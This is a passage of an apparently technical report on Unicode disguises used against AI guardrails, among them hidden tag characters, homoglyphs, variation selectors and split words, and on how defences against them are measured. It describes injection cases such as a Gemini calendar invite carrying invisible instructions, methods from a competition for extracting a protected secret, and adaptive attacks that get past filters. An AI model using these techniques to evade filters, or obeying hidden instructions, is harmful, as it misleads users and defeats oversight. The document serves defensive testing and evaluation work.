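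The log helps people investigate an attack if it stores more than the visible text. FireTail (2026), a company that sells monitoring software, points out that a reviewer may see only an ordinary emoji where variation selectors carry a hidden message. Showing invisible characters as codes in the log solves this. Schwarz adds that each component's log can look normal even when the whole sequence does not, so an investigator must be able to trace a piece of text through all the components.

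### Checking and cleaning in the wrong order

An application with a good filter and a good cleaning program can still fail if it runs them in the wrong order. Suppose the filter blocks the word "teapot" and the cleaning program deletes tag characters. One message contains "teapot" with an invisible tag space after "tea". Another displays only "hello" but also contains "teapot" written in tag characters.

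| Order of steps | "tea", tag space, "pot" | "hello" and a hidden "teapot" |
|---|---|---|
| Check, clean, send the cleaned text | No match, and the model receives "teapot" | No match, and the model receives "hello" |
| Clean, check, send the cleaned text | The filter blocks it | No match, and the model receives "hello" |
| Clean a copy, check the copy, send the original | The filter blocks it | No match, and the model receives "hello" and the hidden "teapot" |

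An application has to clean the text, check the cleaned version and send that same version to the model. If it checks the text before cleaning it, the filter can miss a disguised word that the cleaning then restores. If it cleans only a copy for the filter, the model receives the original, which the filter never checked.

A developer may still prefer to clean only a copy of the input, because cleaning the text the model receives can damage Persian words or flag emoji. The application then has to check the original too. It can subtract hexadecimal E0000 from each tag character's code point, which turns U+E0074 into U+0074 (the letter t), and then check the resulting word.

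A tokeniser that applies NFKC can cause the same fault, because it turns a full-width "teapot" into the plain word after the filter has found no match. This change happens inside the model's software, so the developer would find no mistake in the application's own code.

### Comparing, recording and aligning

Cleaning the input before checking it can also remove evidence of an attack. In the example with the hidden "teapot", the filter passes a harmless "hello", and nobody learns that the message contained anything else. *Unvalidated Trust* therefore proposes comparing the raw and normalised text and recording every code point that normalisation removed or replaced. If risky characters appear next to program code or a database query, the application should ask for approval before continuing.

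The record has to include the code points themselves and not only a count, because the hidden "teapot" and the flag of Scotland both contain six tag characters. A program can tell the two apart from the code points and the character before them.

Schwarz also recommends testing that the filter's tokeniser and the model's tokeniser treat invisible characters, bidirectional controls and lookalikes the same way. A developer can run the same string through each tokeniser and turn the tokens back into text. If only one tokeniser changes the string, for instance by applying NFKC, the filter and the model are processing different text.

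Even if the results match, the filter and the model may interpret the text differently, because interpretation also depends on training. A developer who uses a commercial model over the internet may also have no access to its tokeniser. Schwarz proposed these measures without testing how well they work. Comparing two strings is still worthwhile because it takes little computing, but a difference should lead to a closer check rather than an automatic block, which could stop any message containing a Persian non-joiner.

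### Invisible characters in phishing emails

In early 2026, attackers used the split-word disguise on a large scale. Kochavi and Wolstencroft (2026), in *ASCII smuggling crosses over from AI prompt injection to phishing evasion*, explain that Microsoft had been searching emails for tag characters to find hidden instructions to AI systems. Instead, it found messages offering business loans, with a tag space inside words such as "funding". The messages the researchers sampled contained no instructions to an AI system.

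Microsoft's rule matched about 21,000 messages on 8 February and more than 1.3 million the next day. The text of Microsoft's post gives a peak of 2.37 million on 26 February, but a chart caption gives a peak of over 2.3 million on 11 February. Both may be correct, because the chart covers only the week before and the week after 9 February, and 11 February may be the highest day in that period. TNW's *An AI hacking trick is now being used* treats the two peaks as a contradiction.

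A filter that searches for the exact string "funding" can't match the word when invisible characters split it. Microsoft recommends removing these characters before searching, both in email filters and in front of AI assistants that read email. It cautions that the effect on real filters depends on whether they already remove them, and it doesn't say how many filters failed. ActiveCampaign, the legitimate marketing platform that relayed the messages, told Microsoft that its moderation system reached the same results with and without the invisible characters.

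Microsoft reports that layers that did not depend on tag characters flagged over 99% of the messages. TNW's conclusion that the disguise failed is probably right for Microsoft's customers, although the flagged messages were not necessarily stopped, and Microsoft was assessing its own product. On the busiest day, 1% of the messages would be 23,700, though the rule for tag characters could have caught those.

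The other layers kept working because they used evidence that an invisible character inside a word doesn't change, such as the reputation of the sender and of the links. The 20 busiest sender domains on 9 February had names built from just 28 words, such as "capital", "boost" and "funding". In two weeks that Microsoft measured, about 92% of the messages came from a single block of network addresses.

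An assistant that reads email can benefit from a mail filter's evidence about the sender if the application runs the assistant behind the filter or passes on the filter's verdicts. If a user pastes the email into a chat window, the assistant receives the text without that evidence.

The tag characters also made the messages easier to detect. Microsoft's rule at first flagged ordinary emails containing the flag emojis of England, Scotland and Wales. Once Microsoft excluded those, most of the remaining matches before the campaign came from security software and researchers, so a sudden rise was easy to notice. The heavy use of tag characters ended after 15 May, while the wider phishing campaign continued without them. Microsoft does not explain the change, but the senders may have decided that the characters weren't helping.

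### Layered filters in the SaTML competition

Layers give less protection when they all examine the same text. *Dataset and Lessons Learned from the 2024 SaTML LLM Capture-the-Flag Competition* (Debenedetti, Rando and colleagues, 2024) describes how a contest at a machine-learning security conference tested such layers against determined attackers. Each defending team had to protect a six-character secret in the instructions to GPT-3.5 or Llama 2. The team could add further instructions, a filter written in Python and a filter that used a language model. Both filters edited the model's answers and could take the user's message into account.

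Attackers extracted the secret from each of the 44 accepted defences. Only 4% of the 137,063 chats succeeded, but an attacker could keep trying until one did. Some attackers had the model describe the secret one character at a time, so the answer never contained the string a filter checked for. Others used changes in the filter's behaviour to confirm they had the right secret.

Debenedetti and colleagues conclude that attackers will probably find a way around any filter, even one that protects a short, known string. Their results also suggest that a filter shouldn't reveal exactly what it has caught, although honest users need that information to fix a blocked message.

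In Maloyan's later experiment with data from the competition, three layers of filters still lowered the attack success rate from about 90% to between 15% and 25% (*Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models*, 2026). These figures are for all three layers together, so they don't show how much normalisation contributed.

Maloyan divides the successful attacks into four groups. Normalisation can counter requests written as program code, characters replaced by numbers, and words split into pieces. It has no effect on requests that give the model a plausible reason to reveal the secret, such as testing or debugging, because their spelling is ordinary. For these requests, Maloyan recommends keeping the developer's instructions strictly separate from the user's text.

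Normalising only the input would not be enough even for the other three groups. In Maloyan's examples of numbers and split words, the disguised secret is in the model's answer, so the application would have to normalise the answer too. The models in the competition are now very old, so the percentages are a poor guide to current ones, but attackers still have the advantage of being able to try again.

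### Limiting what the assistant can do

When a filter misses an attack, the damage depends on the assistant's permissions. To arrange the tea tasting, the assistant has to read one email, open one website and create one calendar entry. If the application allows nothing else, a hidden instruction to delete the calendar or forward the user's mail can't succeed. Limiting permissions works equally well against instructions in tag characters, Base64 and plain English, because the filter doesn't have to recognise them.

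Maloyan tested defences of this kind for the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting models to tools. One defence restricts each session to a list of permitted tool calls and checks that nobody has altered them, which adds less than 0.1 milliseconds per call. Another runs code written by the agent in an isolated environment. Across 847 test scenarios, the defences reduced the average attack success rate from 53.7% to 12.4%, though this result again combines several measures.

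Narrow permissions make an assistant less useful, and some tasks need risky permissions. For those tasks, the application can ask the user before it acts. Google says Gemini may ask for confirmation before it deletes calendar events. Gemini also replaces unsafe links in email summaries with "suspicious link removed."

Asking the user to confirm an action protects them only if the question describes the real action. The application should write the question from the data it is about to use, not from the model's description of its plan. It should show any invisible characters as codes. It should ask rarely, because people who see the same question many times a day tend to approve it without reading.

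Limiting an assistant's permissions or requiring confirmation before it acts doesn't help when the harm comes from the answer itself. An assistant that can only read a calendar can still tell its user something false about a meeting.

### Who is responsible

FireTail's researcher demonstrated this problem with Gemini in 2025. vict0ni's *ASCII Smuggling in Google Gemini* describes a calendar invitation whose title looks like "Meeting" to the user but contains more text in invisible characters, which Gemini reads. Cyber Security News reports that FireTail's tests also worked on Grok and DeepSeek, while ChatGPT, Copilot and Claude appeared to remove tag characters. All these products have changed since, so the results may no longer apply.

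FireTail reported the problem to Google on 18 September 2025, but Google took no action. According to BGR's *Google Has No Plans To Fix This Terrifying Gemini Security Vulnerability*, Google replied that the attack "can only result in social engineering", though the wording comes from FireTail's account of the exchange. Android Authority's *Google says it won't fix Gemini security flaw* (2025) interprets the reply as making the end user responsible. Several companies gave LayerX similar reasons for closing its report on deceptive fonts.

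Google's argument is partly right, because a false statement about a meeting does no damage until the user believes and acts on it. But a user can't be expected to notice characters that her screen doesn't show, and she uses the assistant so that she doesn't have to read every invitation herself. Google could have fixed this problem easily by deleting tag characters outside the three flag emoji, as other companies' assistants apparently already did.

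Responsibility is harder to divide when one company provides the model and another builds the application. The provider controls the tokeniser, the model's training and any input cleaning on its own servers. The builder decides which emails and websites the model reads, which tools it can use and what gets logged. Only the builder knows which characters each field has to accept.

FireTail, which has a product to sell, advises application developers not to rely on the security of other companies' models. The advice is sound, because a provider may clean text in its own chat product but leave it unchanged for outside developers. Microsoft also tells organisations to test how their own systems handle tag characters.

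A builder can test an application with the harmless instruction described earlier, written in tag characters. The builder has to send it through each entry point separately, because an application that cleans the user's messages may still pass an email attachment or a tool's output to the model unchanged.

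## How defences are measured without a shared benchmark

Developers can seldom use published attack success rates to choose between guardrails, because researchers count different things as success and test different characters, languages and models. There are standard tests for jailbreaks in general, such as HarmBench, but no test covering all the families of Unicode attack seems to have become standard. The tool garak includes the attacks from *Bad Characters*, but researchers using the same attacks can still score defences differently.

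### What counts as success

Suppose an attacker sends 100 disguised requests to an assistant. The guardrail lets 60 through, the model decodes 30 of those, and it gives a harmful answer to 12. The attack success rate is 60%, 30% or 12%, depending on which step a researcher counts. A better guardrail might stop 20 more requests without preventing any harmful answers, if the model could not have decoded those 20.

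Hackett and colleagues measured the first step of an attack by counting how often a guardrail labelled a malicious prompt harmless. *Ontological Instability and Statistical Amplification* (2026) uses the same kind of measure for a detector of AI-written text. Swapping 5% of the characters for homoglyphs let 13% of the texts escape detection, swapping 20% let 41% escape, and swapping 30% gave no further gain. The average text contained about 60 homoglyphs at the 20% level, but the escape rate doesn't measure whether a person or model could still read the text.

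Graves counted a later step, when a model obeyed a hidden instruction. Gao and colleagues, who tested variation selectors, counted an attack as successful only if GPT-4, acting as judge, scored the answer 10 out of 10 for harm. Sarabamoun (2025), in *Special-Character Adversarial Attacks on Open-Source Language Models*, counted any answer that broke a model's safety policy or followed the attacker's instructions against that policy. Keyword rules classified most answers, and a person checked the doubtful ones.

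In *Experimental Evaluation of Non-Natural Language Prompt Injection Attacks on LLMs*, Nguyen, Kumar and colleagues used a much looser definition of a successful attack. They labelled the answers of 14 models by hand and counted everything except a refusal as a success, including unclear and unrelated answers. The average success rate for Base64 was 46%, but three small Llama and Mistral models couldn't decode it and wrote something unrelated. In Graves's test, this failure would have counted as resistance to the attack.

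Other researchers test how well software labels or cleans text. *SinoGlyphBench* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measures how disguising a Chinese text changes the moderation label a model gives it. *PerceptFence* (Negi and Beshane, 2026) measures whether a secret or a planted instruction can still be recovered after a program has tried to remove it from the text on a shared screen.

| Study | What counts as a successful attack | Systems | Language | Disguises | Texts |
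|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Ontological Instability and Statistical Amplification* | The detector no longer flags the text | 1 detector | English | Homoglyphs | AI-written texts |
| Graves | The output contains only the hidden answer | 5 models | English | Tag characters, zero-width binary | Trivia questions, with and without hidden text |
| Gao and colleagues | A GPT-4 judge scores the answer 10 out of 10 for harm | 4 models | English | Variation selectors | 50 harmful questions |
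| Sarabamoun | The answer breaks policy or follows the attacker's instructions | 7 models | English | 15 types, including all four families | 10 harmful requests |
| Nguyen and colleagues | The answer is anything but a refusal | 14 models | English | Base64, pictures made of letters, split requests, nonsense endings | 10 harmful requests |
| Wang and colleagues | The moderation label becomes wrong | 12 models | Chinese | Split characters and lookalikes | 980 texts, harmful and harmless |
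| Negi and Beshane | The secret or instruction is still recoverable | 1 program and two others for comparison | English | 11 types | Secrets, planted instructions and harmless text |

Three of these tests, by Gao, Sarabamoun and Nguyen and their colleagues, contain only harmful requests, so a filter that blocked every message would get a perfect score on them.

Three of the tests used versions of Mistral's 7-billion-parameter model, two of them with invisible characters. When Gao and colleagues added random variation selectors to their questions, the model gave harmful answers to 28%, compared with 12% when they added no characters. The selectors therefore account for only 16 of the 28 percentage points. In Sarabamoun's test, invisible and other control characters succeeded in 76% of attempts. The two tests used different characters, requests and judges, so their results don't show which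 characters are more dangerous.

Even one set of outputs can produce several rates, depending on the scoring rule. *Unvalidated Trust* lists several rules for scoring a model that has to return a database command containing invisible characters. A strict rule requires the characters to be intact, another accepts codes in their place, and a loose rule counts the command without them. The earlier GPT-4o result of 100 out of 100 was for commands without the characters, so the same outputs would presumably score close to zero under the strict rule. The loose rule is suitable when the concern is that a database will run the command, but the strict rule is better for judging the risk that the invisible characters will get the command past a later filter.

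### An apostrophe that changed the ranking

Reading thousands of answers takes people a long time, so researchers often use a program or another model to judge them. Niloy and Rahaman (2026), in *Systematic Evaluation of Adversarial Jailbreaking Attacks and Defenses*, judged answers from the same seven models both ways. Their program counted an answer as a refusal if it contained a phrase from a fixed list or was shorter than 50 characters, and counted every other answer as a successful attack. Phi-4, a Microsoft model, instead labelled each answer by its content.

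| Judge | Llama 3 8B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Program with a list of refusal phrases | 16.8% | 40.8% |
| Phi-4 | 17.2% | 18.4% |

The program made Llama 3.1 look much less safe than the earlier version of Meta's model, largely because it missed refusals typed with curly apostrophes. The phrases on its list had only straight apostrophes (U+0027), but Llama 3.1 often typed curly ones (U+2019) in words such as "can’t". At least 49 of the 102 answers that the program counted against Llama 3.1 were refusals of this kind. Counting them as refusals lowers the rate from 40.8% to 21.2%, which closes most of the gap between the two versions. NFKC would not have prevented the mistake, because it leaves curly apostrophes unchanged.

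Phi-4's figures may also be wrong. It read only the first 500 characters of each answer, nobody had properly checked its labels against human labels, and it was one of the seven models being tested. For requests in Base64 and similar disguises, it judged 62.3% of the answers at least partly harmful, but only 7.1% fully harmful. Niloy and Rahaman decided to count partly harmful answers after they had the results. A preliminary check by a non-expert found much lower rates of harm.

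### SinoGlyphBench

Wang and colleagues avoided several of these problems, though only for Chinese. Many Chinese characters are made up of simpler ones. For example, 加 ("add") consists of 力 ("strength") and 口 ("mouth"), so someone can write it as 力口 and expect readers to recognise it. The team calls this decomposition. Their other disguise, cross-script substitution, replaces some of the parts with lookalikes from another writing system, such as the Japanese letters カロ for 力口. NFKC doesn't restore the original character in either case, and there is no invisible character to delete.

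The team took 980 Chinese texts from three existing collections of harmful and harmless writing and classed each as hostile to a group, abusive in some other way, benign, or too dependent on context to judge. They also marked the words that decide each label, such as an insult, and made versions that disguised only those words, only the surrounding text, or both. In a smaller set of 157 texts, the deciding words and the surrounding text had equal numbers of replaceable characters.

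Each test compared a model's decision on a disguised text with its decision on the original, under the same conditions. This gave 176,916 paired evaluations of 12 models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview. The team used four main measures:

- Accuracy is the share of texts given the correct one of the four labels.
- The harmful false negative rate is the share of hostile and abusive texts for which a model chose one of the other two labels or gave an unusable answer.
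- The harmful false positive rate is the share of benign and context-dependent texts that a model labelled hostile or abusive.
- The share of correct decisions kept is the number correct on both versions divided by the number correct on the original.

Disguising the texts raised the harmful false negative rate by 6.1 percentage points and the false positive rate by 4.7. The models therefore missed more harmful text and blocked more text that they should have allowed.

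| Part of the text disguised | Fall in accuracy | Correct decisions kept |
|---|---|---|
| Deciding words | 4.4 points | 77.3% |
| Surrounding text | 2.1 points | 81.6% |
| Both | 8.5 points | 68.3% |
| Average | 5.0 points | 75.7% |

The models lost 24.3% of their correct decisions, but accuracy fell by only 5.0 points because some wrong decisions became right. The results for each label imply that accuracy on the original texts was about 50%, so the lost decisions took away about 12 points and the newly correct ones restored about 7. Accuracy on context-dependent texts, for example, rose from 5.9% to 10.1%, perhaps because a model that cannot read a text well is more likely to call it unclear. Models can also change an answer when given the same text twice, so running the original texts again would show how many of the lost decisions were not caused by the disguise.

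#### Could people read the disguised text?

We can learn little from a model's mistake if people can't read the text either, so the team had two annotators identify the original character behind each of 572 disguised forms, without surrounding text. They were right 99.13% of the time, and at least one of them recognised every form. In a separate comparison of 200 pairs, the annotators preferred the cross-script version in 148 cases and the decomposed version in 20, with no clear preference in the rest.

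This is a good check, but it included few cross-script forms. The annotators recognised 100% of the cross-script forms and 99.08% of the decomposed ones. For the overall rate to be 99.13%, only about 30 of the 572 forms can have been cross-script. A larger sample of these would have been useful, because the models had more trouble with cross-script text. Reading whole sentences may also be harder or easier than identifying single characters.

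#### Disagreement over the labels

Two annotators also checked the label of every text, and they often disagreed. The team measured their agreement with Cohen's kappa, which allows for agreement by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. If two people agree on 60% of texts and would agree on 40% by chance alone, kappa is 0.20 ÷ 0.60, or about 0.33. The annotators' kappa was 0.333 for all 980 texts and 0.462 for a subset of 100 that they examined more closely. The team then reviewed the disagreements and settled on final labels.

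With so much disagreement, a model's accuracy partly measures whether its labels match the team's view of what counts as abuse. Models correctly labelled 89.4% of the original benign texts but only 29.6% of the original abusive ones. Comparing two versions of the same text reduces this problem because any mistake in the label applies to both, but the label still determines which decisions count as correct.

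#### Images and warnings

The team also gave the models pictures of the text and tried a prompt warning that someone might have disguised it. The table shows the share of correct decisions the models kept on the set of 157 texts.

| Input | Decomposition | Cross-script substitution |
|---|---|---|
| Text, 12 models | 83.6% | 76.2% |
| Text with a warning, 12 models | 84.6% | 77.6% |
| Image, 10 models | 78.1% | 80.7% |
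| Image with a warning, 10 models | 79.6% | 81.7% |

Images helped with cross-script substitution but hurt with decomposition. A likely reason is that カ looks like 力 in a picture although its code point is unrelated, whereas a model reading 力口 from a picture still has to combine the two parts. Two models couldn't accept images, but leaving them out of the text results hardly changes the comparison, as the other ten kept about 83% for decomposition and 76% for cross-script substitution on text.

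The warning raised every average by less than two points, but it didn't help every model. On text with both parts disguised by cross-script substitution, it raised GPT-5.5's share from 66.7% to 76.8%, while Claude Sonnet 4.6's fell from 62.8% to 58.1%. That drop is about five decisions, so it could be chance. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview's stayed above 90% with or without the warning.

Wang and colleagues say that their results don't definitively rank models. SinoGlyphBench doesn't test invisible characters, reordering or Base64, so a model that does well on it may still follow instructions written in tag characters. The team also warns against treating unusual writing as a sign of harm, because dialect and creative typography can be just as unusual as an attack.

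### Attackers who adapt

A defence that stops every attack on a fixed list may still fail against someone who studies it. In an adaptive test, the attacker uses the system's responses to choose the next attempt. Gao and colleagues compared randomly chosen variation selectors with ones chosen by an automated search that used the model's responses. The table shows the share of 50 harmful questions that each model answered harmfully.

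| Model | No added characters | Random selectors | Selectors chosen by search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna 13B | 0% | 16% | 100% |
| Llama 2 7B | 0% | 2% | 98% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0% | 0% | 80% |
| Mistral 7B | 12% | 28% | 100% |

Anyone who tried only random variation selectors on Llama 3.1 would have concluded that the selectors were harmless. The models tested are old and small, and a service that deletes variation selectors would stop all of these attempts. To test that service adaptively, researchers would have to let attackers study its cleaning program and switch to other characters.

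Before chat assistants existed, researchers bypassed ten published methods for detecting manipulated inputs, and another team later broke thirteen defences by designing an attack for each one, as Negi and Beshane recount.

The result of an adaptive test depends on how many attempts the attacker gets. If each attempt has an independent 1% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in 100 attempts is:

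1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 63%

One study could report that a defence is 99% effective and another that the same defence fails against most attackers, because the two studies allowed different numbers of attempts for each request. A published rate therefore needs to be accompanied by the number of attempts allowed.

### Disguises the developers left out

Developers can also test a defence on a held-out family, a kind of disguise that they did not use while building it. Holding back random examples isn't enough, because a filter with a rule for Cyrillic а will convert it to Latin a in any new sentence. Passing that test doesn't show how the filter would handle a letter it has no rule for.

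Negi and Beshane came close to this by declaring, before scoring their program, which kinds of disguise its rules did not cover. They compared it with Presidio, Microsoft's tool for removing personal data, by measuring the share of secrets and planted instructions that each program made unrecoverable.

| Kind of disguise | PerceptFence | Presidio |
|---|---|---|
| Covered by PerceptFence's rules | 63.5% | 29.4% |
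| Partly covered | 56.9% | 26.3% |
| Not covered | 15.4% | 23.8% |
| All | 39.8% | 26.0% |

PerceptFence wins overall but loses on the disguises it wasn't built for. Its overall score depends on the mix of cases. It would have scored about 54% if 80% of the cases had used disguises it was built for and the rest had used others, and about 25% if those proportions had been reversed. The comparison with Presidio is uneven because many of the cases contained passwords or instructions, which Presidio isn't designed to remove.

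Even the 15.4% overstates how well PerceptFence handles uncovered disguises. One of them put other words around an instruction without changing it, and PerceptFence caught 91.7% of those cases. Without them, its score on uncovered disguises falls to 11.0%, against 25.2% for Presidio.

The team also found a mistake in their test. They had meant to put bidirectional controls between the characters of each secret, but an early version put them only around the outside. This left the secrets intact, and PerceptFence removed all of them. After the team corrected the test, PerceptFence removed 8.7% of them.

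Negi and Beshane wrote both the disguises and the program, as Górski and colleagues did for their Polish classifier. An outside tester would be more likely to think of disguises the developers had overlooked.

### How many tests are enough

Suppose a defence stops all of 100 independent attacks. If its true failure rate is p, the chance of this happening is (1 − p)¹⁰⁰. The highest failure rate that is still plausible at 95% confidence is the one that makes this chance 5%:

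p = 1 − 0.05^(1/100) ≈ 2.95%

A defence that blocks every attack in 100 trials could still have a true failure rate as high as about 3%. At that rate, an attacker would have a 95% chance of at least one success in the next 100 attempts. Dividing 3 by the number of trials gives a quick estimate of this upper limit, so it takes about 3,000 trials without a failure to show that the rate is below 0.1%.

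The same calculation applies to false alarms. In the earlier example of a filter facing rare attacks, the false positive rate would have to fall to about 0.0095% for half the alarms to be real. Confirming a rate that low would take a test of about 31,600 legitimate messages with no false alarms. A service would have to repeat the test for each language.

The calculation assumes independent trials, but 100 disguised versions of one sentence are not independent. A model that refuses the plain sentence will probably refuse most of the disguised versions. Sarabamoun made more than 2,800 attempts, all based on ten requests. The paper's 95% confidence intervals, roughly four points either side of each model's average, are probably too narrow for so few requests.

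Wang and colleagues dealt with this by grouping all the results from one text when they calculated the uncertainty. Their 95% interval for the share of correct decisions kept is 74.0% to 77.4%. Treating every evaluation as independent would have made the interval about six times narrower. Grouping the results by model instead widens it to 71.0% to 81.9%, because 12 models are a small sample of all the models a service might use.

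Testing a defence against one kind of attack, however many times, doesn't show how well it handles another. If all 100 attacks used Cyrillic lookalikes, the 3% limit applies only to those, and the true failure rate for Base64 could still be 100%.

### What a useful benchmark would contain

A general benchmark could start with pairs of plain and disguised texts, as SinoGlyphBench does, so that each result has a baseline. It would need invisible characters, homoglyphs, reordering, re-encoding and combinations of them, with a separate score for each. The organisers should publish some of the disguises and keep others private, replacing the private ones regularly. Otherwise developers could write a rule for each disguise and score highly without improving their defence against other disguises.

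Each disguised text should pass two checks before it counts. First, people who read the language should confirm that a visible message is still legible or that a hidden one doesn't show. The organisers should then turn off the defence and check that each model can recover the harmless instruction described earlier, "Reply with the word tea", when it is written in the same disguise.

Without the second check, a defence gets credit for stopping attacks that would have failed anyway. In another test, Negi and Beshane put 1,560 secrets and personal details into pictures of computer screens and read them with OCR. OCR errors made 592 of them unrecoverable before any defence ran, so the team excluded those. A later version of PerceptFence removed 889 of the remaining 968, or 91.8%. Counting the excluded items as successes would have raised this to 94.9%, and would have given a system with no defence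 a score of 37.9%.

The benchmark also needs plenty of harmless text in many languages. It should include Persian with non-joiners, Yoruba with combining accents, Russian questions about English words, flag emoji, and programmers' questions about Base64. For each language, researchers should report how many texts a filter blocked and how many it altered. On kinds of screen not used during development, PerceptFence removed 97.4% of the secrets but kept only 76.3% of the words needed for the user's task. It deleted the name "payments-db" all 50 times, so an engineer who asked for help with that item could not have got it.

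The organisers would need about 30,000 harmless texts to show a false positive rate below 0.1% in each of ten languages, and the filter would have to pass every one. These texts are easy to collect. The human checks on disguised text would probably cost more, since they require readers of every language.

Researchers should report separately how often the guardrail let a disguised text through, how often the model decoded it, how often the model acted on it and how often the result was harmful. People should check a sample of the judge's decisions in every language, because a judge that relies on a list of English refusal phrases would count a polite refusal in Persian as a successful attack. Researchers should also publish the models' outputs where safe, so others can rescore them with a better judge.

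Test files should store unusual characters as codes such as "\u200B", because a text editor or download tool might otherwise remove or normalise them without warning. A tester could then send the model text that no longer contains the attack and wrongly record a success for the defence.
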